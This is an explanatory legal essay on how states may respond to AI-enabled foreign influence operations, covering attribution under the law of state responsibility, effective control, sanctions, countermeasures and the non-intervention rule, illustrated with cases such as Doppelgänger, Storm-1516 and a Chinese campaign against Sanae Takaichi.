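# What states can lawfully do after attributing AI-enabled foreign influence operations

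## AI-enabled influence operations and the kinds of response

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion or behaviour in another country. States ran such operations long before the internet, with forged letters, planted newspaper stories and front organisations. Online, operators mostly use fake social media accounts and websites that imitate local news, and they often hire private firms to run both. In the last few years, operators have also used generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request.

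A government targeted by a foreign influence operation can protest, expel diplomats, freeze assets, bring charges or seize web domains. In narrow circumstances, it can also take measures against the other state that would otherwise break international law. How far it may go depends much more on who ran the operation and whether the operation broke a rule than on the use of AI.

AI-enabled foreign influence operations often break no law. The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), which conducts the EU's diplomacy, tracks them as "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI). The term covers manipulative behaviour carried out intentionally and in coordination by a state, a private group or a proxy (a company, group or person that acts for a state without being one of its organs). The EEAS calls this behaviour "mostly non-illegal", which causes much of the legal difficulty.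 Few criminal codes, and fewer treaties, forbid lying to a foreign public under a false name.

### What AI adds

AI mainly reduces the labour that influence operations need. One operator can now turn a message into near-identical articles and comments in many languages, clone a voice, fabricate a video of a real person, and give an invented person a face and a biography. Every covert network in the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used generative AI in some form that Meta could identify. Meta considers this a real shift from twelve months earlier.

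OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an unusually good inside view of covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. This person mostly used ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on the campaigns, which the reports called "cyber special operations".

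In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's first female prime minister, who had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. Operators would post negative comments about her, send Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration from email accounts posing as foreign residents, and use fake accounts and co-opted locals to build pressure over the cost of living. They would also accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger about US tariffs to draw attention away from China, and post cheerful material about Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, though it left out Inner Mongolia.

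OpenAI's investigators searched for the campaign and found activity that closely matched it. A hashtag from the status report, roughly "right-wing symbiont", had appeared on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right ties. Hardly anyone saw them. The YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv reached 108. By the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so the surviving material probably understates the effort. Still, ChatGPT's refusal seems to have denied the operators one tool without hindering them much otherwise.

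The operations against dissidents are more disturbing. According to the user, Chinese operators once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. Operators also forged US county court documents and showed them to a social media platform to seek a takedown, published personal details of more than 20 dissidents on a website, and spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the activist Jie Lijian. This is transnational repression, a state's intimidation or silencing of critics who live abroad, and the law treats it differently from the Takaichi memes. In the United States, it is a crime for anyone to pose as a federal officer to frighten someone, but it is generally legal to post a rude cartoon about a foreign politician.

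Most of this comes from one user's account of their own side's work, and people who write progress reports for superiors have reasons to exaggerate. The user claimed 300 operators in a single province, with equivalent teams elsewhere, and more than 100 tactics. But the user also reported some unflattering figures. Of more than 50,000 posts the user's unit had made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI also matched several claims to public traces, including the fake obituary and five Bluesky accounts, all created on the same day, that impersonated the dissident Hui Bo. It had no match for the immigration story, and nothing in its account suggests that AI did more in that episode than tidy the write-up.

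Storm-1516, an operation that the German government has publicly attributed to Russia, relies much more on AI for the deception itself. According to the EEAS, the operators impersonate Western news outlets, rework their content into partisan stories and spread them through networks of fake accounts. Their videos have moved from generic AI voiceovers to cloned voices. The EEAS describes AI video that impersonates real people as increasingly credible, particularly around the 2025 Moldovan elections, but it also finds that average viewers can easily recognise Storm-1516's videos as inauthentic and that engagement stays low. Both findings are probably true of different videos. Because AI makes clips much cheaper to produce, the operators don't need each one to be good.

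Fake personas have also improved. One Russian network that Meta removed used what the company calls "full-stack synthetic personas", with AI-generated photos and videos of the same fictitious people and AI-written biographies and research articles. It had about 200 followers on Facebook and about 200 on Instagram. An Iranian network whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta had about 79,400 Instagram followers, according to *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas to Sway US* (2026), an account of the takedown by the advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement. More elaborate AI work does not obviously bring a larger audience. OpenAI came to a similar view after comparing posts that one Russian operation had generated in the same batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the popularity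 of the posting account seemed to explain the difference better.

### Automation and agents

The newest development is automating the running of an operation. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, could in principle open accounts, write posts, argue with strangers and start again after a ban.

The best-documented case close to this is commercial. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to a network in Israel, which it thinks was an influence-for-hire business with several clients. The operators connected an AI company's programming interface to clusters of automated accounts, which wrote comments tailored to each post and so increased the reach of the network's main accounts, a method they called "Mother-Child". The network attacked candidates ahead of France's 2026 municipal elections, ran partisan content in Togo and Gabon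 and anti-government messaging in Iran and Angola, and aimed a few of its bots at the New York mayoral race. Meta named no client, so a targeted government, such as France's or Togo's, has no state to hold responsible for the operation.

An AI company can cut off a customer like that, but it cannot stop operators from running an open-weights model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. According to the Chinese user's reports, local teams were experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open-weights models, although OpenAI could not confirm this. If the reports are right, refusals and bans by American companies will matter less over time, and governments will have to do more of the responding.

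On X, at least, AI agents had not taken over the opening of accounts. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study of the platform from 2024 to 2026 by the US contractor Two Six Technologies, found that Russian and Chinese operators each kept between 5,000 and 11,000 inauthentic accounts active, with no major increase, and halved their number of posts. They reused old accounts for new campaigns. The company suggests that the operators may lack the skill to use agents to open accounts, or that X's defences may be good enough to stop them. The study covers only one platform, but it gives reason to doubt that more AI necessarily means more accounts and posts.

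### The scale, as far as anyone can count it

The EEAS detected 540 incidents worldwide in 2025. Ukraine was the most frequent target, with 112, followed by France with 107, Moldova with 94 and Germany with 71. AI was involved in 147 incidents (27%), up from 41 the year before. The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the remaining 65% unattributed, though it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks in those.

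The EEAS describes these figures as a selective, time-bound sample that doesn't represent overall activity, and it does not monitor every region or language. It found 88% of the recorded content on X, which it explains partly by X's easier access to data. The count of 540 therefore covers only what one team could see, and part of the jump in AI use may come from analysts getting better at spotting it. The unattributed share is probably more useful to governments. In about two-thirds of incidents, the EU's own analysts strongly suspected who was responsible but made no attribution.

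The figures also leave open whether these operations work. The EEAS reports that much of the AI material was poor and drew little organic engagement. Companies still keep finding state-linked users. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered one Russian and one Iranian operation that between them used fake journalists and a fake think tank. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. She writes that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of such campaigns, but that whether they shift public opinion remains an open question. That uncertainty matters for the choice of response, because a government that cannot show harm will find an expensive response hard to justify.

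### Three meanings of attribution

Technical attribution means tracing an operation to its operators through evidence such as domain registrations, payments and account behaviour. Political attribution is a government's decision to name a state as responsible. Legal attribution is a finding that the law treats the conduct as that state's own.

Technical, political and legal attribution are easy to confuse. When OpenAI linked a ChatGPT account to Chinese law enforcement, that was technical attribution by a private company, and it bound nobody. If Tokyo announced that China had run the campaign against Takaichi, that would be political attribution, which Tokyo could base on whatever evidence it found convincing. Legal attribution would be fairly straightforward if the operators were police officers on duty, since the police are an organ of the state, and considerably harder if they were employees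 of a marketing firm. The EEAS percentages are technical attributions, so the 29% assigned to Russia is not a legal finding against Russia in any particular case.

Platforms need to establish less than governments do before they respond to an influence operation. Meta removes networks that coordinate to deceive people about who is behind them, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic, so it can act without finding that a state is responsible. How much a government must establish depends on how it wants to respond.

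### What a government can do

The mildest responses are acts of retorsion, which are unfriendly but break no legal obligation, so they are lawful whatever the other state has done. Examples include summoning an ambassador, expelling a diplomat, cancelling a visit and ending voluntary aid. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a host state expel a diplomat at any time without giving a reason. Retorsion is especially practical when attribution is as uncertain as it is in these cases, because a government that expels a diplomat and later turns out to have blamed the wrong country has embarrassed itself but has not broken international law. However, a state cannot withhold as retorsion something it has promised by treaty to provide.

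A government can also respond under its own law. It can list a person or organisation under a sanctions law, which freezes assets and usually bars entry, and it can prosecute operators or seize their domains. The EEAS describes EU sanctions as the product of "a political and administrative process, not a criminal justice one", so a listing does not require a conviction. Prosecutors need an offence, and the EEAS mentions fraud, illegal financing and cybercrime. It stresses that law enforcement targets the unlawful conduct around an operation, not its narrative. The fake immigration officials would therefore be a more promising case for a prosecutor than the Takaichi hashtag.

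A measure that domestic law authorises may still breach international law. Barring a foreign propagandist from entry normally breaches no duty to the propagandist's state, but freezing the reserves of that state's central bank may well breach one, even if a domestic statute allows it. A court-approved operation against servers in another country may well breach a duty too. If a measure does breach a duty, the government needs an excuse that international law recognises.

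A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act that aims to make another state stop a wrongful act or repair the harm. For example, a government might suspend its performance of a treaty or disable the computers from which an operation runs. It may do so only if the other state has first committed an internationally wrongful act, meaning conduct that is legally attributable to that state and breaches an obligation it owes. For influence operations, the usual candidate is the rule of non-intervention, which prohibits coercion, though states dispute what counts as coercive. Further conditions govern how a government carries out a countermeasure and when it must stop. Unlike retorsion, a countermeasure is unlawful if the government has misjudged either the culprit or the law.

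A state cannot lawfully use force in self-defence against an influence operation alone. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that only the gravest uses of force qualify as armed attacks. A cyber operation that killed people or wrecked a power station might qualify, but a cloned voice or a fake news site involves no force, however much it damages an election. The EEAS describes Russian influence campaigns in 2025 that accompanied drone incursions and sabotage in Poland, Romania, Lithuania and Estonia, but any argument for self-defence in those cases would have to rest on the drones and the sabotage.

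## How much proof of state responsibility each response needs

The people who run influence operations often hold no government post. They work for marketing firms and think tanks, or sell videos and comments by the piece. To hold a state legally responsible for their work, a government must connect them to that state under the rules in the Articles on State Responsibility, which were written by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat the Articles' main rules on attribution as customary law, which binds every state, even though the Articles are not a treaty.

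Whether conduct is attributable to a state and whether it is unlawful are separate questions. Russia could have written every word on a fake news site without breaking any rule, and a plainly harmful operation may have no state behind it.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Article 4 covers a state's organs, such as ministries, courts, the army and the police, down to the local level. Under Article 7, an organ's conduct still counts as the state's when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. If Chinese police officers ran the campaign against Takaichi as part of their job, China would be responsible even if a provincial office had exceeded its authority.

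Article 5 extends the rule to bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm that runs a prison, but only while they are using those powers. A contract to run fake news sites would not qualify, since running them doesn't require governmental authority. A state-owned broadcaster is normally a separate company in law, so its output becomes the state's conduct only if the government gives it public powers or uses its control to bring about a particular result.

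Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible by acknowledging and adopting someone else's conduct as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, and other Iranian authorities complied. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the occupation had become an act of the Iranian state. Approval alone is not enough, so a Russian official who shares a forged video and praises it has probably not made it an act of the Russian state. Article 11 rarely helps with covert operations, because the state behind one usually denies involvement.

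For contractors, the important rule is usually Article 8. It attributes private conduct to a state if the people who carried it out were in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct the injured state is complaining about.

### Effective control

In two cases about armed groups, the ICJ worked out how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for what the group does. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. In *Nicaragua v. United States* the Court held the United States responsible for its own support but not for all the contras' abuses. Heavy subsidies and even general control over a dependent force were not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective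 control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

The Court applied the same test to the July 1995 massacre at Srebrenica in the *Bosnian Genocide* case. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the Court read the Genocide Convention as forbidding states to commit genocide through their own organs or through people under their firm control. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serb forces substantial support and paid some of their officers. The Court first found that those forces did not depend on Belgrade so completely that the law should treat them as one of its organs, partly because their leaders had disagreed with Belgrade about strategy. It then found no proof that Belgrade had instructed or effectively controlled the perpetrators.

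Bosnia had argued that genocide consists of many separate acts, so the ICJ should assess control over the whole campaign. The Court refused and required instructions or effective control for each operation in which violations occurred. It also rejected the looser "overall control" test that the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used in the *Tadić* case. Under that test, a state had to go beyond financing and equipping a group and take part in planning and supervising its military operations. The ICJ pointed out that the tribunal tried individuals and did not need to rule on state responsibility. In any case, the *Tadić* judges applied the looser test only to organised military groups and required specific instructions where individuals acted alone, so it is unclear whether the test would have covered a public relations firm.

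### The Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations company, is probably the best-documented contractor of this kind. It ran Doppelgänger, an operation that cloned the websites of Western news outlets and filled them with invented stories. The EU first sanctioned the agency in 2023 and listed it again on 16 November 2026 under a newer sanctions regime, together with 24 of its employees. The EU describes the agency's projects as funded, directed and supervised by the Russian Presidential Administration (*EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The Council of the EU also alleges that the agency's major foreign operations require approval from Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. Martin (2026) reports in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation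 contractor* that officials including Sofia Zakharova oversee the daily work.

The Presidential Administration is an organ of the state, so what Kiriyenko and Zakharova do in their official capacity is Russia's own conduct. The agency is a company, and the published allegations don't suggest that Russian law gives it public powers. It might count as an organ if it depended completely on the Kremlin, but the ICJ has said that treating an entity this way must be exceptional, and a firm that gets all its income from one client can still choose its own methods. Attributing the agency's conduct to Russia therefore depends on Article 8.

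Funding alone does little to establish state responsibility. The United States funded the contras, but the International Court of Justice did not attribute their violations to it. General supervision doesn't do much more. The allegation about approval is the most useful one, because it connects a named official to particular operations. If Kiriyenko approved the agency's campaign around the 2024 European Parliament elections, and his staff paid for it and followed its progress, the fake sites and articles that were an integral part of it would very likely count as Russia's conduct, even if nobody in the Kremlin read them. But the Council describes a standing practice of approval. If major operations always need approval, this one probably had it, but a government relying on Article 8 would still want evidence of the approval itself. Smaller operations may never have needed it.

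The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, obtained hacked correspondence between the agency and the Presidential Administration, along with internal agency documents, which come closer to showing an instruction. According to these documents, Kiriyenko helped initiate Doppelgänger and, in spring 2022, discussed a propaganda campaign in the West with Ilya Gambashidze, the consultant who went on to run it. That summer the Kremlin decided to launch the operation in five European countries. Another Kremlin official, Alexander Kharichev, was primarily responsible for overseeing a campaign against the government in Kyiv from early 2023.

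US prosecutors had already named Kiriyenko in 2024, when they seized domains they linked to the agency. Prosecutors, journalists and the Council therefore reached similar conclusions, although their agreement is weaker evidence if they drew on the same leaked files. Contractors also have reasons to exaggerate how closely important people follow their work. Even so, the case for attributing the agency's main campaigns to Russia looks strong, and stronger than the case for attributing most influence operations that governments have named.

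The evidence of state responsibility is weaker for outlets and people further from the Kremlin. The agency reported to the Kremlin on the work of Yerevan First, a website that attacked Armenia's leaders before the June 2026 election. That suggests the Kremlin was interested in the site, but it doesn't show that anyone there ordered it. In Israel, The Insider found links between participants in the agency's campaign and local journalists, influencers, rabbis and members of parliament. A rabbi who repeats the claim that Western weapons for Ukraine reach Hamas is not acting on Russia's instructions merely because the agency brought the story to his attention.

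The effective control test is hard to apply to contractors partly because the ICJ developed it for armed groups, whose operations usually have a place and a date. An influence campaign can run for years, with themes set at the top and new material every day, so it is often unclear whether it is one operation or several thousand. A state that leaves the details to a firm may also have less control than one that edits every headline, so a state could try to avoid responsibility by keeping its instructions vague.

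However, a state is also responsible for what its own officials do. The United States was responsible for its support to the contras regardless of who controlled them, and Russia is responsible for Kiriyenko's part in commissioning Doppelgänger. The injured state would still have to show that commissioning the operation broke a rule of international law.

Germany's findings on Russia show why the wording of an attribution matters. In December 2025, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over a cyberattack on its air traffic control service and over Storm-1516's activity during the federal election campaign. Ukrinform's *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat* reports that Germany held the GRU, Russian military intelligence, responsible for the cyberattack. The GRU is a state organ, so Article 4 would make the attack Russia's conduct. For the influence campaign,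 the ministry's spokesman named a Moscow think tank and a group called the Two-Headed Eagle Movement, and said the GRU supported them. That support is reason enough to summon an ambassador, but under the ICJ's test it would not by itself make the campaign Russia's conduct.

### What each response requires

| Response | What the government must establish | Who can test it | If the government is wrong |
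|---|---|---|---|
| Protest, expulsion or other retorsion | Nothing in law | No court, though the accused state and the public can object | Embarrassment, and perhaps an expulsion in return |
| EU listing | A solid factual basis for the reasons given against each person or company | The EU's courts, if someone on the list sues | The court can annul the listing |
| US criminal charges | Probable cause to charge; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | A grand jury or judge, then normally a trial jury | Dismissal or acquittal |
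| Countermeasure | That the other state really did commit a wrongful act, which requires both attribution and breach | Nobody beforehand; perhaps an international court afterwards | The government has itself broken international law and may owe reparation |

EU listings and US charges concern people and companies, so neither requires legal attribution to a state. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) describes the people listed in November as responsible for actions "on behalf of the Russian Federation". That wording is looser than Article 8, which the Council doesn't have to meet. Its listings have to satisfy EU sanctions law and survive review by the EU's courts. The Council listed the agency's caricaturists and a system administrator alongside its "chief ideologue", Andrey Perla. Evidence of what each of them did for the campaigns supports these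 listings better than evidence of what the Kremlin told them to do.

Prosecutors must likewise prove what a defendant did. A fraud charge may not require proof of any link to a government, but a charge of acting as an unregistered foreign agent requires proof of a foreign principal. A jury could convict every employee of a contractor without deciding whether a state was legally responsible for the contractor's work.

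A government with good evidence about an operation can still be careless in identifying the people it sanctions. According to The Insider's *Half of the Russians in new EU sanctions package* (2026), 29 of the 30 people listed in the November decision had no passport number and 16 had no date of birth. The entry for Elena Grigoreva, an agency employee, has neither, and Russia's business registry alone has 279 active sole traders with that name. Banks may therefore fail to identify her or refuse service to someone else with her name. The Insider also reported that the EU used a large language model to help prepare an earlier package, which included companies that had long since closed.

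Countermeasures carry much more legal risk. A government that takes one cannot defend itself by showing that it investigated carefully and believed its evidence. International law has no agreed standard for how certain a government must be before acting, so a cautious government may decline to act on evidence that a bolder one would accept. Any countermeasure must also meet other conditions, including proportionality.

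In *Bosnian Genocide* the ICJ demanded "fully conclusive" evidence for an accusation as grave as genocide, and it would presumably accept somewhat less for an influence operation. But the ICJ cannot hear a case against a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction, and Russia is unlikely to consent to one about Doppelgänger, so a court might never settle who was right. A government that got the attribution wrong might worry more that the accused state would take countermeasures in return, which it could do lawfully if the government's own measure was unlawful.

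### Whether governments must publish their evidence

Most governments that have published legal positions on cyber operations see no duty to publish evidence. Switzerland says the injured state has discretion over whether to attribute an operation, and finds no obligation to disclose the information behind that decision. But it thinks a government should substantiate an allegation that another state organised or carried out an unlawful act. Costa Rica also finds no requirement to publish evidence and no specific evidentiary threshold for legal attribution, though it thinks states should consider all relevant information. Both cite a non-binding 2015 report by a group of government experts at the UN. Their papers are about cyber operations but apply general rules of state responsibility, so the same reasoning should hold for influence operations.

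A government can substantiate an accusation without publishing evidence, for instance by briefing allies or showing the accused state part of the file. Intelligence agencies usually prefer this, because publishing an intercept lets the other side know which channel to stop using. Germany's spokesman said his government was fully confident, could prove its claims, and had no need to give the ambassador lengthy evidence. Outsiders had to take his word for it. That assurance was enough for a protest, but it would be a weak basis for asking other countries to join a stronger response.

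A person on an EU sanctions list can challenge the listing in the EU's courts, so the Council must be able to support its reasons with evidence it can show to judges. US prosecutors must likewise share evidence with a defendant who comes to trial. An accused state has no comparable right to see the evidence before another government takes a countermeasure against it, even though a countermeasure depends on a legal finding about that state's responsibility.

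### What AI changes

Investigators used to learn a good deal from the material itself, such as a clumsy translation, a stolen profile photo or the same grammatical mistake on twenty accounts. Language models remove many of these clues and make it easier to plant false ones, because an operator can ask for text that reads like another country's propaganda. Costa Rica describes technical attribution as difficult because of spoofing and "false flags", which are operations made to look like someone else's work. Language models will probably make it harder, and payments, infrastructure and human sources will matter more as evidence.

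An operator who uses a company's hosted model, however, may give that company unusually direct evidence. The provider may have kept the prompts, drafts, times of use and account details. The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement uploaded status reports on the campaigns for editing. Such reports can show who answers to whom and what superiors asked for. This is the sort of evidence needed under Article 8, and The Insider could obtain it only from hacked files. The reports still show only one side of the relationship, and may exaggerate it.

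Operators can run an open-weights model on their own machines, which leaves no provider with logs that a court could order it to hand over. Attribution is still possible through other traces, such as domain registrations, payments and the fake accounts themselves. But if careful operators switch to local models, the operators in AI companies' reports will increasingly be the careless ones.

How far a government can rely on a company's report depends on what it wants to prove. AI companies and platforms are good at showing that accounts belong together because they see data nobody else has. They are often fairly well placed to identify a likely operator, but they usually have to infer from much thinner evidence whether that operator was following a state's instructions. The hashtag that OpenAI traced from the user's status report to public posts is good evidence that the user knew about a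 real campaign. The connection to Chinese law enforcement is OpenAI's own conclusion, which outsiders cannot check.

Japan could lawfully summon the Chinese ambassador on that report alone. The Council could not list anyone without knowing their name. US prosecutors could treat the report as a lead and use a warrant to obtain the underlying logs, which would be much better evidence than the company's summary. Before taking a countermeasure, Japan would want proof from its own agencies that the operators were police acting officially or were following a state organ's instructions, because it could not excuse a mistake by blaming OpenAI.

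Germany used its own intelligence in the Storm-1516 case, and Microsoft had separately assessed the campaign as Russian and state-controlled. Their agreement is reassuring if they had different evidence. But if German analysts started from Microsoft's list of accounts, they may have repeated its mistakes, and governments rarely reveal enough for outsiders to tell whether this happened.

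## When an influence operation breaks international law

Attribution establishes only who was responsible. Before taking countermeasures, a government must also show that the operation broke a rule of international law. States developed most of the potentially relevant rules for other purposes, such as stopping each other from arming rebels or sending police across a border.

### Non-intervention

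The ICJ gave the standard account of non-intervention in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Interference breaches the rule only if it is coercive and concerns a matter that each state may decide for itself, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. The Court called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it.

The International Court of Justice's findings on the facts in Nicaragua v. United States give only a rough idea of what it meant by coercion. The Court found that the United States intervened by paying the contras, even though merely supplying money was not a use of force. It also found that cutting Nicaragua's aid and sugar quota and imposing a trade embargo was not intervention, but did not explain why. According to the Cyber Policy Portal's summary, Denmark's position is that neither treaties nor customary law define coercion.

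The requirement that a state be free to decide the matter is usually easy to meet. A matter can meet it even if treaties regulate the subject, as long as they leave the state some choice. Human rights treaties require genuine elections, for example, but each country picks its own voting system and polling day. An operation aimed at an election or at a government's response to an epidemic therefore nearly always meets the requirement. A foreign campaign to make a government stop torturing prisoners would not, because no state is free to torture.

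Coercion is much harder to define. The narrowest reading limits it to force, threats of force and support for armed rebels, because states agree on little else. Almost no influence operation would qualify under that reading. But governments that have published their views generally treat some election hacking, such as changing the vote count, as unlawful intervention, even though it involves neither force nor rebels.

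*International law and the challenge of disinformation* (Smulders, 2026), a Leiden doctoral thesis, applies two broader readings of coercion that the legal scholar Marko Milanovic set out in 2023. In one, coercion as extortion, a state makes a demand and threatens or inflicts harm to get its way. For example, a government might threaten to release fabricated recordings of a foreign prime minister unless she withdraws from a treaty. This reading fits the Netherlands' definition of coercion as compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily. Covert influence operations rarely work like this, because the operators make no demand and the target government often doesn't know the operation exists.

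If coercion is understood as control, a state coerces another by depriving it of control over a decision, with or without a threat. Secretly altering a vote count is coercive in this sense because the country no longer chooses its own government, even if no minister's calculations have changed. This view also explains why funding rebels is intervention even if the funder demands nothing. *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard treatise, similarly describes intervention as interference that in effect deprives a state of control over the matter in question, and Britain's attorney general has used almost the same words.

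The control reading needs limits, since much ordinary foreign policy reduces other governments' control over something. Milanovic favours requiring both intent to deprive the state of control and a serious effect. Failed attempts would still count, since a foreign-backed coup plot is intervention even if the police uncover it in time. The African Union also regards unsuccessful attempts as unlawful, according to *Prohibition of intervention*, a page maintained by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Several states, including Germany and New Zealand, require intent, but many others have not addressed the question.

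### Whether deceiving voters coerces a state

The argument against treating influence operations as coercion is that people who have watched a fabricated video still go to the polls and choose for themselves, and officials count their votes correctly. Domestic politicians also lie during campaigns, and this is not usually called coercion of the state. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by international lawyers of how the law applies to cyber operations, distinguishes persuasion, criticism and propaganda from coercion because they only influence voluntary choices.

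However, the first edition, published in 2013, listed spreading false news on the eve of an election as an example of prohibited intervention. The position changed without any court deciding the point, which shows how unsettled the question is among specialists. Willmer (2023), in *Does Digitalization Reshape the Principle of Non-Intervention?*, finds that scholars who try to fill the gaps in the rule reach starkly different results.

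The opposing argument is that deception can defeat a choice as thoroughly as a threat can. For this reason, domestic law lets people escape contracts that they were fraudulently tricked into signing. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Smulders quotes, thinks that manipulation becomes coercive when it is so deceptive that it destroys voluntary choice. The international lawyer Nicholas Tsagourias starts from the people's right to govern themselves. If a government's authority comes from its voters, a foreign state that corrupts how they form their views has interfered with the source of that authority, even if the government still functions normally.

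Smulders accepts much of this but would weigh together the campaign's scale and intensity, its methods and the intent behind it. Deliberate falsehood, coordinated distribution, hidden authorship and invented identities would all be signs of coercion. Smulders concedes that most disinformation operations would not meet this test and that states have not agreed on how to weigh these factors.

The fraud analogy is hard to apply to elections. A judge in a contract case can ask whether the lie led this person to sign, but in an election with millions of voters, nobody can usually say whether a set of videos changed the result, or even whether many people believed them. Lawyers who count failed attempts don't need that proof, but they still need some way to distinguish a campaign that could have taken control from one that was never likely to. The legal scholar Henning Lahmann argues that disinformation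 nobody notices cannot be coercive. On that view, the campaign against Takaichi, with its single-digit YouTube audiences, would fall well short of coercion.

Covertness alone is also a weak legal test. It is relevant because hiding the author stops voters from discounting a message based on who sent it. But an accurate article published under a false name is covert and does little to deprive voters of a free choice. A foreign leader could also spread a very damaging lie openly.

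The clearest dividing line is between lies that try to influence what people choose and lies about how to make that choice. Milanovic and Michael Schmitt drew a similar line for epidemics in an article that Smulders quotes. They argued that a false announcement that a hospital had stopped taking COVID-19 patients could be intervention, because it would directly block the government's plan for handling the disease. The announcement would prevent people from following the plan without persuading them to oppose it.

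This line would leave some troubling operations lawful. A sufficiently large campaign might damage an election so badly that the state could no longer rely on the result. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the authorities released intelligence about a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate. If another state was legally responsible for such a campaign, Romania could argue fairly persuasively that it had lost control of its election. A sceptic could still reply that a Romanian court decided to rerun it.

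### What governments have said about disinformation

States' published views matter because customary law develops from what states do and what they accept as law. Gooden's *Disinformation and Deepfakes in Conflict* counted 42 states with published positions on how international law applies to cyber operations, of which only seven addressed disinformation directly. Six of them (Austria, Costa Rica, Germany, New Zealand, Poland and the United States) discussed it under the principle of non-intervention, and the Netherlands discussed its effects on human rights.

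The count depends on what qualifies as addressing disinformation directly. Iran is not among the six, although Smulders finds its condemnation one of the clearest. Norway refers to unduly influencing public opinion. The table lists the positions most specific about false information or public opinion, roughly from broadest to narrowest.

| State | What it treats as possible unlawful intervention |
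|---|---|
| Costa Rica | False news, hostile propaganda and electoral disinformation campaigns |
| Iran | Manipulating an election by cyber means, or "engineering" public opinion just before one |
| Austria | Large-scale campaigns meant to compel a state to change its behaviour, such as false corruption claims that bring down a government |
| Poland | Wide-scale, targeted disinformation, particularly if it leads to civil unrest |
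| New Zealand | A prolonged, coordinated campaign that significantly undermines a state's response to a pandemic |
| Germany | Disinformation that deliberately incites violent upheaval and so seriously disrupts an election |

Germany, a frequent target of influence operations, compares the worst disinformation to support for insurgents, which keeps its test for intervention close to the facts of *Nicaragua*. Nothing the government has published about Storm-1516 suggests that the operation caused violence on that scale, so Germany would struggle to call it intervention under its own standard.

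Western governments have reasons to be cautious about outlawing foreign falsehoods. In 1981 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration that called on states to combat false news that could amount to interference in other states' affairs. It passed by 120 votes to 22 over Western opposition, and because of that opposition Smulders does not treat it as customary law. China and Russia still argue for extensive state control over information within their borders. A ban on foreign falsehoods could help France against Doppelgänger, but it would also give Beijing a legal complaint against foreign reporting on Xinjiang that it calls false.

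Newer statements have settled little. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published their positions on cyber law before the final session of a UN working group on cyber security in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. The group's final report reaffirmed that international law applies, but Gooden calls it a missed opportunity because it did not explain how. A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, held its first plenary in July 2026. China submitted a paper calling for respect for "digital sovereignty" and every country's freedom to choose its AI technologies without coercion. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), does not mention disinformation.

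Some scholars want to change the coercion test. The Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* calls coercion increasingly outdated for operations that spread disinformation or destabilise elections. The criticism may be right, but governments have not taken it up. The states that have set out their views on non-intervention still rely on coercion, even when they define it more broadly.

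### Sovereignty

Because coercion is hard to show, an injured state might prefer to rely on sovereignty, its right to govern its own territory and affairs. A breach of sovereignty does not require coercion. But governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break or only a principle from which more specific rules follow.

Britain accepts that sovereignty is fundamental, but holds that it does not specifically prohibit any cyber operations beyond those that breach the rule of non-intervention. Most other states that have addressed the question disagree, and so does the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. The United States has been more guarded. It accepts that a remote cyber operation short of force or intervention may sometimes be unlawful, but it rejects an absolute ban on remote operations involving computers in another country. If an operation interfered with Britain's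 affairs without coercing it, Britain's own position would rule out the most obvious legal complaint, that the operation violated its sovereignty.

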